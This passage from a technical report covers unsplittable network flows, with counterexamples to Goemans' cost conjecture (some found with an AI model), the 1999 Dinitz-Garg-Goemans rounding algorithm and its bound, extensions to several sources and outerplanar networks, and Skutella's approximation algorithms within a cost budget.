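Unequal path costs cannot force a larger increase. If the largest of the three path costs is fixed, the ratio is a quotient of two linear functions in each of the other two, so it is largest when each of them is either zero or equal to the largest. If either is zero, at most two terminals have a positive path cost. The shares of any conflicting pair add up to less than 1, which makes the ratio less than 1. This leaves only the case where all three path costs are equal. Adding costs to the free arcs cannot force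 a larger increase either, because it raises the fractional cost by at least as much as it raises the minimum unsplittable cost.

The two measures trade off against each other. For $\lambda$ between 1 and 9/8, the same calculation gives a largest possible ratio of

$$\frac{2}{2\sqrt{2\lambda} - 1}.$$

The forced increase falls from 9.4% at $\lambda = 1$ to 5.4% at 1.05, 1.7% at 1.1 and zero at 9/8. The table compares five instances on this graph. The second and third are among the six that GPT-5.6 Pro produced for Ge and colleagues, and the third is the $n = 2$ case of the family above.

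| Demands | Cheap-path flows | Costs per unit | Fractional cost | Lowest unsplittable cost within $d_{\max}$ | Increase | Rules out violations below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 10, 15 | 5, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 2 | 58 | 60 | 3.4% | 16/15 ≈ 1.067 |
| 9, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 2 | 7, 9, 7 | 125 | 126 | 0.8% | 10/9 ≈ 1.111 |
| 16, 12, 16 | 4, 7, 4 | 3, 4, 3 | 92 | 96 | 4.3% | 17/16 ≈ 1.063 |
| 40, 30, 40 | 10, 16, 10 | 3, 4, 3 | 236 | 240 | 1.7% | 11/10 = 1.1 |
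| 100, 70, 100 | 30, 39, 30 | 7, 10, 7 | 1,290 | 1,400 | 8.5% | 101/100 = 1.01 |

The instance with demands 9, 7 and 9 has smaller demands than Rybin's and rules out more, although its cost gap is less than 1%.

### What random rounding can no longer promise

The version of the conjecture without costs is about writing a fractional flow as a weighted average of unsplittable flows, and we can read the weights as probabilities. If a planner picks one of these flows at random with those probabilities, the expected load on every arc equals the fractional load. If the conjecture were true, the flows could be chosen so that each one also keeps every arc within the limit. A depot could then draw a new plan each day, match its fractional loads on average, and never exceed the limit on any arc.

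In Rybin's instance, no lottery over outcomes within the limits can match the loads exactly in expectation. Matching them would require an average of 16/15 cheap paths, but each of these outcomes uses at most one.

A lottery can keep the expected loads exact if it sometimes breaks a limit. The simplest method chooses each terminal's path independently, with probabilities equal to the fractional shares. It puts two or more terminals on cheap paths, and so breaks a limit, in 13 draws out of 45. Coordinated choices do better:

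| Terminals on cheap paths | Probability |
|---|---|
| $t_1$ only | 4/15 |
| $t_2$ only | 5/15 |
| $t_3$ only | 5/15 |
| $t_1$ and $t_2$ | 1/15 |

Terminal $t_1$ then uses its cheap path with probability $5/15$, $t_2$ with probability $6/15$ and $t_3$ with probability $5/15$, as in the fractional flow. Only the last outcome breaks a limit, by one unit on the arc $s \to u$.

Alternatively, the lottery can respect the limits in every outcome but let expected loads exceed the fractional loads. Suppose it puts exactly one terminal on its cheap path, choosing $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ with probabilities 9/29, 11/29 and 9/29. The expected load on each costly arc is then 30/29 of its fractional load, an increase of about 3.4%, and no other arc's expected load rises. No lottery that respects the limits can guarantee a smaller increase on every arc. If every expected load were less than 30/29 of the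 fractional load, the expected cost would be less than $58 \times 30/29 = 60$, so some outcome within the limits would cost less than 60, but none does. The forced cost increase is the same 3.4% because the equal path costs in Rybin's instance make it as large as possible for this fractional flow.

The two forms of the conjecture are also equivalent for larger violations, so no random rounding method can keep expected loads exact on every network and guarantee a violation below 9/8 in every outcome. The original guarantee still holds on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Majthoub Almoghrabi, Skutella and Warode (2024) proved in *Integer and Unsplittable Multiflows in Series-Parallel Digraphs* that the required averages always exist on these networks.

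### Counterexamples on other graphs

The conjecture can fail without Rybin's graph or a triangle of conflicting pairs. Ge and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Pro for a counterexample whose graph does not contain Rybin's, even after deleting vertices and arcs and merging consecutive arcs. It returned a graph with nine vertices and four terminals. This graph does not contain Rybin's because its source has two outgoing arcs, Rybin's has three, and none of those operations can add an outgoing arc to the source.

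| Terminal | Demand | Cheap path | Flow on it | Costly path | Flow on it | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t_1$ | 13 | $s \to u \to v \to w \to t_1$ | 3 | $s \to u \to t_1$ | 10 | 60 |
| $t_2$ | 12 | $s \to u \to v \to t_2$ | 11 | $s \to u \to t_2$ | 1 | 65 |
| $t_3$ | 10 | $s \to u \to v \to w \to x \to t_3$ | 7 | $s \to t_3$ | 3 | 78 |
| $t_4$ | 13 | $s \to u \to v \to w \to x \to t_4$ | 2 | $s \to u \to v \to t_4$ | 11 | 60 |

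Only the last arc of each costly path has a cost, and sending a whole demand along any costly path costs 780. The largest demand is 13. Three combinations of cheap paths exceed the limits:

- $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ together overload $u \to v$. Their demands total 35 and their fractional flows on it total 21, while $t_4$ sends 13 units across this arc whichever path it takes.
- $t_1$ and $t_4$ overload $v \to w$, with 26 units against a fractional load of 12.
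- $t_3$ and $t_4$ overload $w \to x$, with 23 units against a fractional load of 9.

Every choice of three terminals contains one of these combinations, so an unsplittable flow within the limits uses at most two cheap paths and costs at least $2 \times 780 = 1560$. The fractional shares on cheap paths add up to $1561/780$, just above 2, and the fractional flow costs 1559.

The only conflicting pairs are $t_1$ with $t_4$ and $t_3$ with $t_4$. Two pairs cannot form an odd cycle, so they would not produce a counterexample on their own. The counterexample also requires the first combination, in which three terminals together overload an arc even though any two of them fit.

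Each of the three combinations needs an allowance of 14, so this instance forces a violation of at least 14/13, or about 1.077. If the numbers are changed so that $t_2$ sends its whole demand along its cheap path in the fractional flow, the other three terminals have the same three conflict conditions as in Rybin's graph, with $t_3$ in the middle. This graph can therefore also force violations arbitrarily close to 9/8.

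In a repeat of the experiment, the model found a graph with five terminals on which the fractional flow costs $71/24$ and every unsplittable flow within the limits costs at least 3, about 1.4% more. The instance rules out violations below 25/24.

Ge and colleagues then had the model search systematically. It built each candidate by adding one shortcut per terminal to a tree with at most twelve vertices and three to five terminals. After removing vertices that made no difference, it found 10,045 distinct combinations of tree and shortcut positions. Many of these impose the same load conditions, because the conditions depend only on which terminals' path choices affect each arc. The combinations produce only 572 different patterns of which choices affect which arcs. If one pattern has a counterexample, the same demands and path flows give a counterexample on every graph with that pattern.

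| Terminals | Patterns | Patterns with a counterexample | Combinations covered | Tree shapes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 39 | 19 | 212 | 24 |
| 5 | 528 | 306 | 2,317 | 67 |
| Total | 572 | 326 | 2,535 | 94 |

The 94 shapes include the tree inside Rybin's graph. A separate program checked all the counterexamples in exact arithmetic. The list of combinations is complete within the stated size limits, but the search over demands and flows is not, so the other patterns may also have counterexamples.

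The only successful pattern with three terminals is Rybin's, so all six graphs that share it have the same limit of 9/8. For four and five terminals, the search tested only for failures at a violation of $d_{\max}$ and did not maximize the violation, so some of these graphs may force more than 9/8.

### Encoding any list of forbidden combinations

Afrasyab proved that load limits can forbid any combination of cheap paths, provided each terminal can use its cheap path when no other terminal does. For any list of forbidden combinations with at least two terminals each, there is an acyclic network whose load limits permit exactly the choices that contain none of those combinations. The network's size grows in proportion to the number of terminals plus the total length of the list.

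The construction lets each original terminal be reached through its own chain of free arcs or through a costly direct arc. Each chain contains one checkpoint arc for every forbidden combination that includes its terminal. Each forbidden combination also has an auxiliary terminal, reachable only through one of that combination's checkpoints. All demands are 1.

In the fractional flow, each original terminal sends $1/4$ along its chain, and each auxiliary terminal divides its demand equally among its checkpoints. A forbidden combination has at least two members, so each checkpoint has a fractional load of at most $1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4$ and a limit of at most $7/4$, which is too small for two whole demands. If every terminal in the combination uses its cheap path, they occupy all of its checkpoints and the auxiliary terminal has no available path. If at least one member takes its direct arc instead,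 the auxiliary terminal can use that member's checkpoint.

The proof also has to cover unintended paths. For example, an auxiliary terminal's goods may enter a chain early and cross other checkpoints on the way. The restriction still applies to such a detour, because the last step before the goods reach the auxiliary terminal always crosses one of that terminal's own checkpoints.

This theorem does not turn every list of forbidden combinations into a counterexample, because all demands in the construction are equal and Goemans' conjecture is true for equal demands. A counterexample also needs a fractional flow that is not an average of the permitted choices, and the demands that produce such a flow can weaken the conflicts.

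Afrasyab's second construction uses unequal demands. It arranges $2k + 1$ original terminals in a ring so that no two neighbours can both use their cheap paths, which means at most $k$ terminals can use them. In the fractional flow, each original terminal sends slightly more than $k/(2k+1)$ of its demand along its cheap path, so these shares sum to slightly more than $k$. The original terminals each have demand less than 1 and the auxiliary terminals have demand 1, so $d_{\max} = 1$.

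The smallest violation that permits a cost-preserving unsplittable flow can be brought arbitrarily close to

$$\frac{k+2}{2(k+1)},$$

but never reaches it. This is $3/4$ for a ring of three terminals and $2/3$ for a ring of five, and it approaches $1/2$ as the ring grows. All of these values are below 1, so the networks in this family satisfy Goemans' conjecture.

The weakness comes from the auxiliary terminals. Each chain has two checkpoints joined by a connecting arc. The costs in effect reward flow across the connecting arcs, whether it serves an original terminal or an auxiliary one. With a large enough allowance, all the original terminals can use their direct arcs while each auxiliary terminal's demand travels along the free chain and across a connecting arc to a second checkpoint. This routing collects more of the reward than the fractional flow does.

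If $t$ is the fractional load on each connecting arc, the detour becomes possible at a violation of $1 - t$. A smaller $t$ would raise this threshold, but the total share must exceed $k$, and the fractional flow on each direct arc must be large enough for neighbours to conflict. These two requirements force $t$ above $k/(2(k+1))$, which gives the limit above.

Afrasyab also checked a ring of five exactly, on a network with 31 vertices and 45 arcs. The fractional flow costs $905/102$, or about 8.87. There are 59,049 unsplittable flows. When the allowed violation is $7/12$, the cheapest one within the limits costs $1/102$ more than the fractional flow. When it is $79/120$, still well below 1, an unsplittable flow within the limits costs only 5.

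Rybin's network has the same triangle of conflicts as the ring of three but needs no auxiliary terminals. Its three terminals overload the shared chain with their own demands, and each has only two paths, so there is no detour. The triangle therefore rules out violations up to 9/8 on Rybin's graph but only up to 3/4 in Afrasyab's family.

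## Guarantees without costs, which still stand

The counterexamples do not affect the 1999 theorem, because its proof is an algorithm that never uses costs. The approximation results that Dinitz and colleagues derived from the theorem do not depend on Goemans' conjecture either.

### The algorithm

The algorithm builds each terminal's path backwards, from the terminal to the source. It first removes any directed cycles from the fractional flow. Then it looks for a terminal with an incoming arc that carries at least the terminal's whole demand. When it finds one, it moves the terminal back to the start of the arc, subtracts the demand from the arc's flow, and deletes the arc if no flow remains. Once a terminal reaches the source, its path is the route it took, in reverse.

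Eventually every incoming arc of every remaining terminal carries less than that terminal's demand. The algorithm must then concentrate the flow on fewer arcs, which it does by repeating four steps:

1. **Label the singular arcs.** An arc is singular if there is only one way to continue from its end: the end vertex and every vertex reachable from it have at most one outgoing arc.
2. **Find an alternating cycle.** Start at any vertex and follow arcs forward until reaching a vertex with no outgoing arcs, which must hold a terminal. Leave it backwards along a different incoming arc, and continue backwards until some vertex has another outgoing arc. Go forward again from there. When the walk returns to a vertex it has already visited, the closed loop is the cycle.
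3. **Shift flow around the cycle.** Lower the flow on the forward arcs and raise it on the backward arcs by the same amount. Stop when a forward arc is empty or when the flow on a backward arc has risen to the demand of a terminal at its end.
4. **Move terminals.** A terminal may move back across a non-singular arc that carries at least its demand. It may cross a singular arc only if the arc carries exactly its demand, so that the arc then disappears. If both moves are possible, the singular arc takes priority.

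The shift in step 3 doesn't change the difference between inflow and outflow at any vertex, so the flow still satisfies all the demands. In *Unsplittable Flows*, Cho and Wein summarize step 4 as moving terminals whenever possible, but never across a singular arc that would remain after the move.

### A run on the seven-vertex instance

Rybin's instance shows how the algorithm works and where it ignores cost. At the start, no arc into a terminal carries the terminal's whole demand, so the algorithm goes straight to the four steps. This is one possible run, calculated for this report:

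| Round | Units shifted | Arcs that lose flow | Arcs that gain flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $s \to t_1$, $v \to w$, $w \to t_2$ | $v \to t_1$, $s \to t_2$ | $t_2$ takes its costly path |
| 2 | 5 | $u \to v$, $v \to w$, $w \to t_3$ | $u \to t_3$ | $t_3$ takes its costly path |
| 3 | 6 | $s \to t_1$ | $s \to u$, $u \to v$, $v \to t_1$ | $t_1$ takes its cheap path |

In round 2, the flow on $u \to t_3$ rises from 10 to 15, so $t_3$ can move back to $u$. The arc $s \to u$ carries 24 units and is not singular, so $t_3$ then moves to the source, leaving 9 units on that arc.

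Only $t_1$ remains in round 3, with 9 units arriving along the chain and 6 along its direct arc. The run in the table shifts the 6 units onto the chain, for a total cost of 60. If the search had followed the chain forward, it would have shifted the 9 units onto the direct arc. All three terminals would then have taken their costly paths, for a total cost of 90.

The algorithm has no rule for choosing between these two directions, so the result depends on which arc the search happens to follow first, regardless of costs. A rule that always picks the cheaper direction would not fix this, because the reverse direction is not always allowed. In round 2, shifting flow the other way would send more of $t_3$'s demand along its cheap path, but it would also raise the flow on $u \to v$, which is not singular at that point. The bound on load depends on raising the flow only on singular arcs.

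### Why the excess stays below the largest demand

Every backward arc in an alternating cycle is singular. The backward walk starts at a vertex with no outgoing arcs and continues only through vertices whose sole outgoing arc is the one just used, so there is only one way forward from any arc on the walk. A singular arc stays singular until the algorithm deletes it, because the algorithm never adds arcs.

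The flow on an arc therefore cannot rise before the arc becomes singular. Each terminal that crosses the arc before then uses up part of the arc's original flow $x(a)$, so these terminals' demands add up to at most $x(a)$. If they add up to exactly $x(a)$, the arc disappears. Otherwise, at most one more terminal can cross after the arc becomes singular, because that crossing deletes the arc. In both cases, the final load is less than $x(a) + d_{\max}$.

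In the run above, $t_3$ crosses $s \to u$ before that arc becomes singular and $t_1$ crosses it afterwards. The final load is 30, below the limit of 39.

The argument also proves the stronger result that, on every arc, one can leave out a single demand so that the rest add up to less than the original load. Dinitz and colleagues use this version for some of their approximation results. They also report that Leonid Zosin strengthened the bound by showing that it still holds after raising the demand of any one chosen terminal to $d_{\max}$.

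The proof must also show that the search for a cycle never gets stuck. It would get stuck at a vertex that holds a terminal but has only one incoming arc, because it could not leave backwards. If every incoming arc carries less than the demand of some terminal at the vertex, the vertex must have at least two incoming arcs. The only other case is when a terminal has just moved to a vertex $v$ across a singular arc and cannot continue, because the next arc is also singular and carries more than the terminal's demand. The arc it crossed was the only one leaving $v$ and has now disappeared, so the surplus flow into $v$ must serve another terminal there. That terminal's demand exceeds the flow on every incoming arc, so $v$ again has at least two incoming arcs.

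Each round deletes at least one arc, so a network with $m$ arcs needs at most $m$ rounds. With $n$ vertices and $k$ terminals, the running time is $O(nm + km)$. The theorem also covers undirected networks, once each edge is replaced with two opposite arcs and any flow that runs both ways is cancelled.

### Why the bound cannot be smaller

Suppose a depot supplies ten warehouses, each by its own main road. Each warehouse has one local customer, who wants 9 tonnes and can receive them only from that warehouse. An eleventh customer wants 10 tonnes and can receive them from any warehouse.

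A fractional flow can send the eleventh customer 1 tonne through each warehouse, so every main road carries 10 tonnes. An unsplittable flow must send all 10 tonnes through one warehouse, whose main road then carries 19. That is 9 tonnes more than in the fractional flow, or 0.9 of the largest demand. With $q$ warehouses, local demands of $q - 1$ and a final demand of $q$, the additive violation is $1 - 1/q$ of the largest demand, which approaches 1 as $q$ grows.

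This is the construction of Dinitz and colleagues, rescaled to whole numbers. They also point out that each local customer can be replaced by many tiny ones with the same total demand, so a single large demand is enough to make the bound tight.

The bound is slightly better when all capacities are whole numbers and every demand is a power of one half (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). The load on any arc then exceeds its capacity by at most the largest demand minus the smallest, because the excess and the largest demand are both multiples of the smallest demand, and the excess is strictly less than the largest demand.

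### Congestion, rounds and the share of demand routed

The theorem leads to approximation algorithms for three problems. The first is to minimize the congestion factor. The second is to divide the terminals into as few rounds as possible, so that an unsplittable flow within the capacities can serve each round. The third is to serve as much of the total demand as possible in a single round.

Jon Kleinberg obtained the first constant bounds for all three in 1996. Stavros Kolliopoulos and Clifford Stein improved them in a 1997 conference paper and published a journal article on the problem, *Approximation Algorithms for Single-Source Unsplittable Flow*, in 2002. The table gives the constants that Dinitz and colleagues report, under the no-bottleneck assumption and for networks where a fractional flow fits the capacities. The last column shows how bad their worst examples are.

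| | Kleinberg, 1996 | Kolliopoulos and Stein, 1997 | Dinitz, Garg and Goemans, 1999 | Worst example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion factor | 16 | 3.23 | 2 | approaches 2 |
| Rounds needed | a constant, not stated | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| Share of demand routed in one round | a constant | 0.075 | 0.226 | below 0.3845 |

If no fractional flow fits the capacities, the 1999 results still give approximation factors of 2 for congestion, 5 for the number of rounds and 4.43 for the demand routed. The factor of 2 for congestion is the best possible relative to the fractional flow. A better factor might be possible relative to the best unsplittable flow, but no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee one below 3/2 unless P = NP.

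The bound of five rounds comes from treating small and large demands separately. For demands of at most half the smallest capacity, we make two copies of the network, each with half the capacity and half the fractional flow, and let each terminal receive its demand through either copy. By the theorem, unsplittable routing adds less than half the smallest capacity to any arc, so the load in each copy stays within the original capacity. Each path lies within one copy, so each copy becomes a round.

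The larger demands need three copies. If an arc's capacity is at least one and a half times the smallest capacity, it can hold a third of its capacity plus one whole demand. On an arc with less capacity, the fractional load in each copy is smaller than every large demand. By the stronger version of the theorem, at most one path can use that arc, and a single demand always fits.

Dinitz and colleagues combine two methods to route a large share of the demand in one round. The first again uses copies of the network and works well when demands are small compared with the capacities. The second raises every demand below a threshold to that threshold, rounds the capacities down to multiples of the threshold, and solves the resulting problem with equal demands. The algorithm tries both methods with many thresholds and keeps the best result, which always serves more than 22.6% of the total demand.

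The second method uses a minimum-cost flow calculation because it has to favour terminals with larger original demands. It does not need Goemans' conjecture, since classical flow theory already covers equal demands.

Without the no-bottleneck assumption, the congestion guarantee weakens from 2 to 5. The algorithm starts from a fractional flow that sends each demand only over arcs large enough to carry it. It then groups demands that differ by at most a factor of two and rounds each group separately. On an arc of capacity $c$, rounding all the groups adds at most $2c + c + c/2 + \dots = 4c$ to the fractional load.

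Dropping the assumption weakens the guarantee more when the aim is to serve as much demand as possible. *The Inapproximability of Maximum Single-Sink Unsplittable, Priority and Confluent Flow Problems* (2015) gives an algorithm that does not need the assumption, but its approximation factor is $O(\sqrt{m}\,\log n)$, which grows with the size of the network.

### Several sources

In *Unsplittable Transshipments*, Debgupta, Morell and Skutella (2026) extended the theorem to networks with several sources. Each source has a fixed supply and may serve any terminal, using at most one path to each, but a terminal may receive goods from several sources. They proved that any fractional flow on an acyclic network of this kind can be turned into an unsplittable one with less than $d_{\max}$ of extra load on every arc.

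A natural approach is to add an artificial source, connect it to each real source by an arc that carries that source's supply, and run the 1999 algorithm. Debgupta and colleagues use only cycles that avoid the artificial source, because shifting flow around a cycle through it would change how much each real source sends.

If the search finds no such cycle, it has reached a terminal's vertex from which every backward route leads to the artificial source. Apart from that source, these routes form a tree leading to the vertex. The flow in the tree meets all the demands on it except for an amount $y$, which arrives on the arc by which the search reached the vertex. The algorithm divides one terminal at the vertex into two parts, one with demand $y$ and one with the rest. It serves the rest and all the other terminals on the tree through the tree, then deletes the tree. It moves the part with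 demand $y$ back along the arc on which $y$ arrives, and continues.

The resulting flow uses at most as many paths as the number of sources plus the number of terminals, minus one. Running the algorithm with all arcs reversed replaces the largest demand in the bound with the largest supply, so a flow can always achieve the bound with the smaller of the two. Shifting flow in the opposite direction limits how far loads can fall instead of how far they can rise.

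Letting terminals draw on many sources does not improve the bound in general. In the full version of the paper, Debgupta and colleagues construct a network where each terminal can receive goods from $k + 1$ sources but gets most of its demand of 1 from one dedicated source. The fractional flow divides that source's supply of $1 - k/q$ equally among $q - k$ parallel arcs, so each carries $1/q$. An unsplittable flow must send the whole supply along one arc, which raises that arc's load by $1 - (k+1)/q$. For any fixed $k$, this increase approaches the largest demand as $q$ grows.

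The congestion factor of 2 carries over under the no-bottleneck assumption, but the bound on rounds does not, because goods that a source sends in one round are no longer available in the next. Four rounds are enough if the largest demand is at most a quarter of the smallest capacity, and six if it is at most a third. The number of rounds is still bounded for demands closer to the smallest capacity, but the formula already gives several hundred when the largest demand is just under half that capacity. It is an open question whether any constant number of rounds is enough when the largest demand equals the smallest capacity.

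None of these theorems uses Goemans' conjecture, which the paper mentions only as motivation for studying costs. The paper's closing conjecture, a two-sided bound for several sources, is false because it includes the Morell–Skutella conjecture that Bérczi and colleagues disproved.

### Fixed pairs of sources and destinations

The problem is much harder when each demand has its own source and destination. Debgupta and colleagues note that no bound like the one in the 1999 theorem can hold for such multicommodity flows in general. Researchers have therefore looked for classes of networks where a bound of a constant multiple of $d_{\max}$ does hold.

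Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg (2026), in *Pinning on Tight Cuts*, proved that $2d_{\max}$ is enough in undirected outerplanar networks, which can be drawn without crossings so that every vertex lies on the outer boundary. Alemán Espinosa and Kumar's earlier bound, in *Unsplittable Multicommodity Flows in Outerplanar Graphs* (2025), was $3.6d_{\max}$.

The new proof splits the network along tight cuts, where the capacity across the cut equals the demand that has to cross it. Demands with both ends on the same side cannot use any of that capacity, so every feasible fractional flow keeps them on their own side. The algorithm simplifies one side of the cut, finds paths in the simplified network, and then routes those paths through the side it simplified.

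The process ends with single rings, for which an older theorem limits the excess to $\tfrac12 d_{\max}$ on one chosen edge and $\tfrac32 d_{\max}$ on the others. When the algorithm reassembles the pieces, an edge can receive $\tfrac32 d_{\max}$ from one stage and $\tfrac12 d_{\max}$ from the other, so the bound is $2d_{\max}$.

Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg also constructed outerplanar networks that force violations arbitrarily close to $\tfrac43 d_{\max}$. The smallest of these has five inner faces and forces $1.25d_{\max}$. Outerplanar networks are therefore harder than some single-source problems, which can always be solved with a violation below $d_{\max}$, and the violation they force is close to the limit for rings. The table gives the bounds that Alemán Espinosa and Schlomberg report for undirected networks, in multiples of $d_{\max}$.

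| Network | Always enough | Sometimes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Outerplanar | 2 | 4/3 |
| Planar even with an added edge joining each source to its destination | 2 | 1.5 |

Alemán Espinosa, Kumar, Joseph Poremba and Bruce Shepherd proved the bounds in the last row, also in 2026. In the same work, they showed that in undirected series-parallel networks, the load on each edge can be kept to at most twice its capacity plus $7.2d_{\max}$.

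The outerplanar proof relies on the results for rings and on a 1981 theorem of Haruko Okamura and Paul Seymour, not on Goemans' conjecture. Their theorem covers planar networks in which all sources and destinations lie on the boundary of one face. In these networks, a fractional flow exists whenever every cut has enough capacity for the demand that must cross it. Outerplanar networks are a special case. It is still unknown whether a constant multiple of $d_{\max}$ is enough for all the networks the theorem covers.

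## Approximation algorithms with a cost limit

A planner with a fixed budget cannot rely on the 1999 algorithm, but can use Skutella's 2002 algorithm. Its guarantee of a congestion factor of 3 still holds because it does not depend on Goemans' conjecture. The conjecture's failure rules out one way to achieve a factor of 2 within the budget, but that factor may still be possible.

### Demands that divide one another

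Skutella starts with demands that each divide the next larger one, such as 5, 10, 10 and 40. Goemans' conjecture is true for such demands, and the algorithm that proves it works through the sizes from smallest to largest. For each size $\delta$ it does the following:

1. Round the load on every arc up to the next multiple of $\delta$ and treat the result as the arc's capacity.
2. Find a flow within these capacities that serves all the remaining terminals, costs no more than the current flow and has a multiple of $\delta$ on every arc.
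3. Give each terminal of demand $\delta$ a path that carries flow, and subtract $\delta$ from the load on each arc of the path.

Step 2 can start from the current flow. If a vertex touches one arc whose load is not a multiple of $\delta$, it touches at least two, so these arcs contain a cycle when we ignore their directions. The algorithm shifts flow around the cycle until a load on it becomes a multiple of $\delta$, then repeats with another cycle. It can shift flow in either direction, so it can always choose one that does not raise the cost. The 1999 algorithm cannot freely choose the direction, because its bound on load allows flow to rise only on singular arcs.

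Steps 1 and 2 both rely on divisibility. In step 2, every remaining demand is a multiple of $\delta$, which guarantees that a suitable flow exists. With demands of 10 and 15, there is no such flow, because a flow in units of 10 cannot deliver 15. In step 1, after the first round, the loads are already multiples of the previous size $\delta'$, which divides $\delta$, so rounding up adds at most $\delta - \delta'$ to any arc. The first round adds less than the smallest demand, so the additions telescope to a total of less than $d_{\max}$. With sizes 5, 10 and 40, for example, the three rounds add less than 5, at most 5 and at most 30, for a total below 40.

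The same calculation gives a slightly stronger bound. By the time the algorithm has routed the largest demand on an arc, the load there has risen by less than that demand, so the other demands on the arc add up to less than the original load.

Morell and Skutella (2022), in *Single source unsplittable flows with arc-wise lower and upper bounds*, proved the version of the result without costs by induction on the number of terminals. They write the fractional flow as a weighted average of flows whose values are multiples of the smallest demand, fix a path for the terminal with that demand in each flow, and repeat the argument for the remaining terminals. For divisible demands, a planner can therefore draw a random plan whose load on each arc equals the fractional load on average and never exceeds it by more than $d_{\max}$.

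Rybin's demands of 15, 10 and 15 are not divisible, because 10 does not divide 15. In any counterexample on Rybin's graph, the smallest demand must be more than half the largest but less than the largest, so it cannot divide the largest.

### Arbitrary demands

For arbitrary demands, Skutella's algorithm rounds each demand down to a size that fits the divisible case, finds paths for the rounded demands, and then sends the original demands along those paths. It rounds $d_i$ down to $\bar d_i$, the largest of $d_{\min}, 2d_{\min}, 4d_{\min}, \dots$ that does not exceed $d_i$, where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest demand, so every demand shrinks by less than half.

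The fractional flow must shrink too, so for each terminal the algorithm removes $d_i - \bar d_i$ units, always from the most expensive path to that terminal that still carries flow. This step requires an acyclic network, so the algorithm first cancels any flow around directed cycles.

Removing the most expensive flow keeps the final cost down. Let $P_i$ be the path that terminal $i$ receives. The divisible algorithm never uses an empty arc, so $P_i$ still carried flow after the removals. Every path from which the algorithm removed flow to terminal $i$ was therefore at least as expensive as $P_i$. Sending the missing $d_i - \bar d_i$ units along $P_i$ costs no more than the removal saved, and the total is at most the cost of the original fractional flow. Stavros Kolliopoulos and Clifford Stein had earlier rounded the demands up instead, which could double the cost.

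For the load, consider an arc and leave out the largest demand that uses it. The other shrunken demands add up to less than the fractional load $x(a)$, and restoring them less than doubles each one. The final load therefore satisfies

$$y(a) < 2x(a) + d_{\max}.$$

The factor of 2 comes only from rounding the demands. If rounding shrinks no demand by more than a factor $\theta$, the same proof gives a bound of $\theta x(a) + d_{\max}$.

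Finer rounding can reduce the factor. In a second version, Skutella rounds down to sizes spaced by a factor of $\sqrt2$ instead of 2. These sizes no longer all divide one another, but every second one does, so the algorithm splits the terminals into two groups and routes each group separately. Each group can leave one whole demand over on an arc, and one of the groups contains only demands below $d_{\max}/\sqrt2$. The bound becomes

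$$y(a) < \sqrt2\,x(a) + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)d_{\max},$$

which is better than the first bound when $x(a)$ is more than about 1.21 times $d_{\max}$.

### The method on Rybin's instance

The smallest demand in Rybin's instance is 10, so the algorithm sets all three demands to 10. It removes 5 units from $t_1$'s costly path and 5 from $t_3$'s, which lowers the fractional cost from 58 to 38. The loads on the three arcs of the chain are then 19, 14 and 9, and step 1 rounds them up to 20, 20 and 10.

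Only one choice of paths fits these capacities and costs at most 38. In it, $t_1$ and $t_3$ use their cheap paths and $t_2$ uses its costly path, for a total cost of 30. When the demands are restored to 15, the cost stays at 30 but the load on $u \to v$ rises to 30. The fractional load there is 14, so the excess is 16, one unit more than the bound in Goemans' conjecture.

One could also measure the sizes down from the largest demand, as $d_{\max}, d_{\max}/2, d_{\max}/4$ and so on. The proof still works, because each demand still shrinks by less than half. The demands become 15, 7.5 and 15, and the paths change, but the final cost and the excess are the same:

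| | Sizes measured from the smallest demand | Sizes measured from the largest demand |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken demands | 10, 10, 10 | 15, 7.5, 15 |
| Cost of the reduced fractional flow | 38 | 50.5 |
| Terminals on cheap paths | $t_1$ and $t_3$ | $t_2$ and either $t_1$ or $t_3$ |
| Final cost | 30 | 30 |
| Arc with the largest excess | $u \to v$ (30 against 14) | $s \to u$ (40 against 24) or $v \to w$ (25 against 9) |
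| Excess | 16 | 16 |

In the second column, the divisible algorithm needs two rounds. If it chooses $t_1$ and $t_2$, the first round sends all of $t_2$'s 7.5 units and half of $t_1$'s demand along the chain, and the second moves the rest of $t_1$'s demand there. Before the demands are restored, the load on $s \to u$ is 37.5, within the conjecture's limit of 39. Restoring $t_2$ from 7.5 to 10 raises the load to 40, which exceeds the limit.

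No cost-preserving method can do better than an excess of 16 on Rybin's instance. Skutella's general bound is much looser, allowing a load of up to 43 on $u \to v$.

### Guarantees within a budget

To minimize congestion within a budget, we start as in the problem without costs, by finding the smallest $\alpha \ge 1$ for which some fractional flow within the budget fits capacities of $\alpha u(a)$. Under the no-bottleneck assumption, rounding this flow gives loads below $2\alpha u(a) + d_{\max} \le 3\alpha u(a)$, so the congestion is within a factor of 3 of the best possible. For divisible demands, the factor is 2.

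Skutella also adapted the method to the other problems that Dinitz and colleagues had studied without costs. The table compares their guarantees.

| | Without costs, Dinitz and colleagues | Within the budget, Skutella |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion factor | 2 | 3 |
| Congestion factor without the no-bottleneck assumption | 5 | $3 + 2\sqrt2 \approx 5.83$ |
| Rounds needed if a fractional flow fits the capacities | 5 | 8 |
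| Share of demand routed in one round | 0.226 | 0.125 |

Four of the eight rounds route the demands up to half the smallest capacity, and the other four route the larger ones. As in the 1999 proof, each round comes from a copy of the network, and here each copy carries a quarter of its group's fractional flow. For the small demands, the load on an arc in one copy is below $2 \cdot u(a)/4 + u(a)/2 = u(a)$, the arc's capacity.

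The same calculation works for the large demands on any arc with capacity at least $2d_{\max}$. On a smaller arc, the fractional load in each copy is below $d_{\max}/2$. The algorithm shrinks every large demand to $d_{\max}/2$, and all but one of the shrunken demands on the arc must add up to less than $d_{\max}/2$. At most one large demand can therefore use the arc, and a single demand always fits.

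The total cost of the eight rounds stays within the budget. One of them carries at least an eighth of the total demand, which gives the last row of the table.

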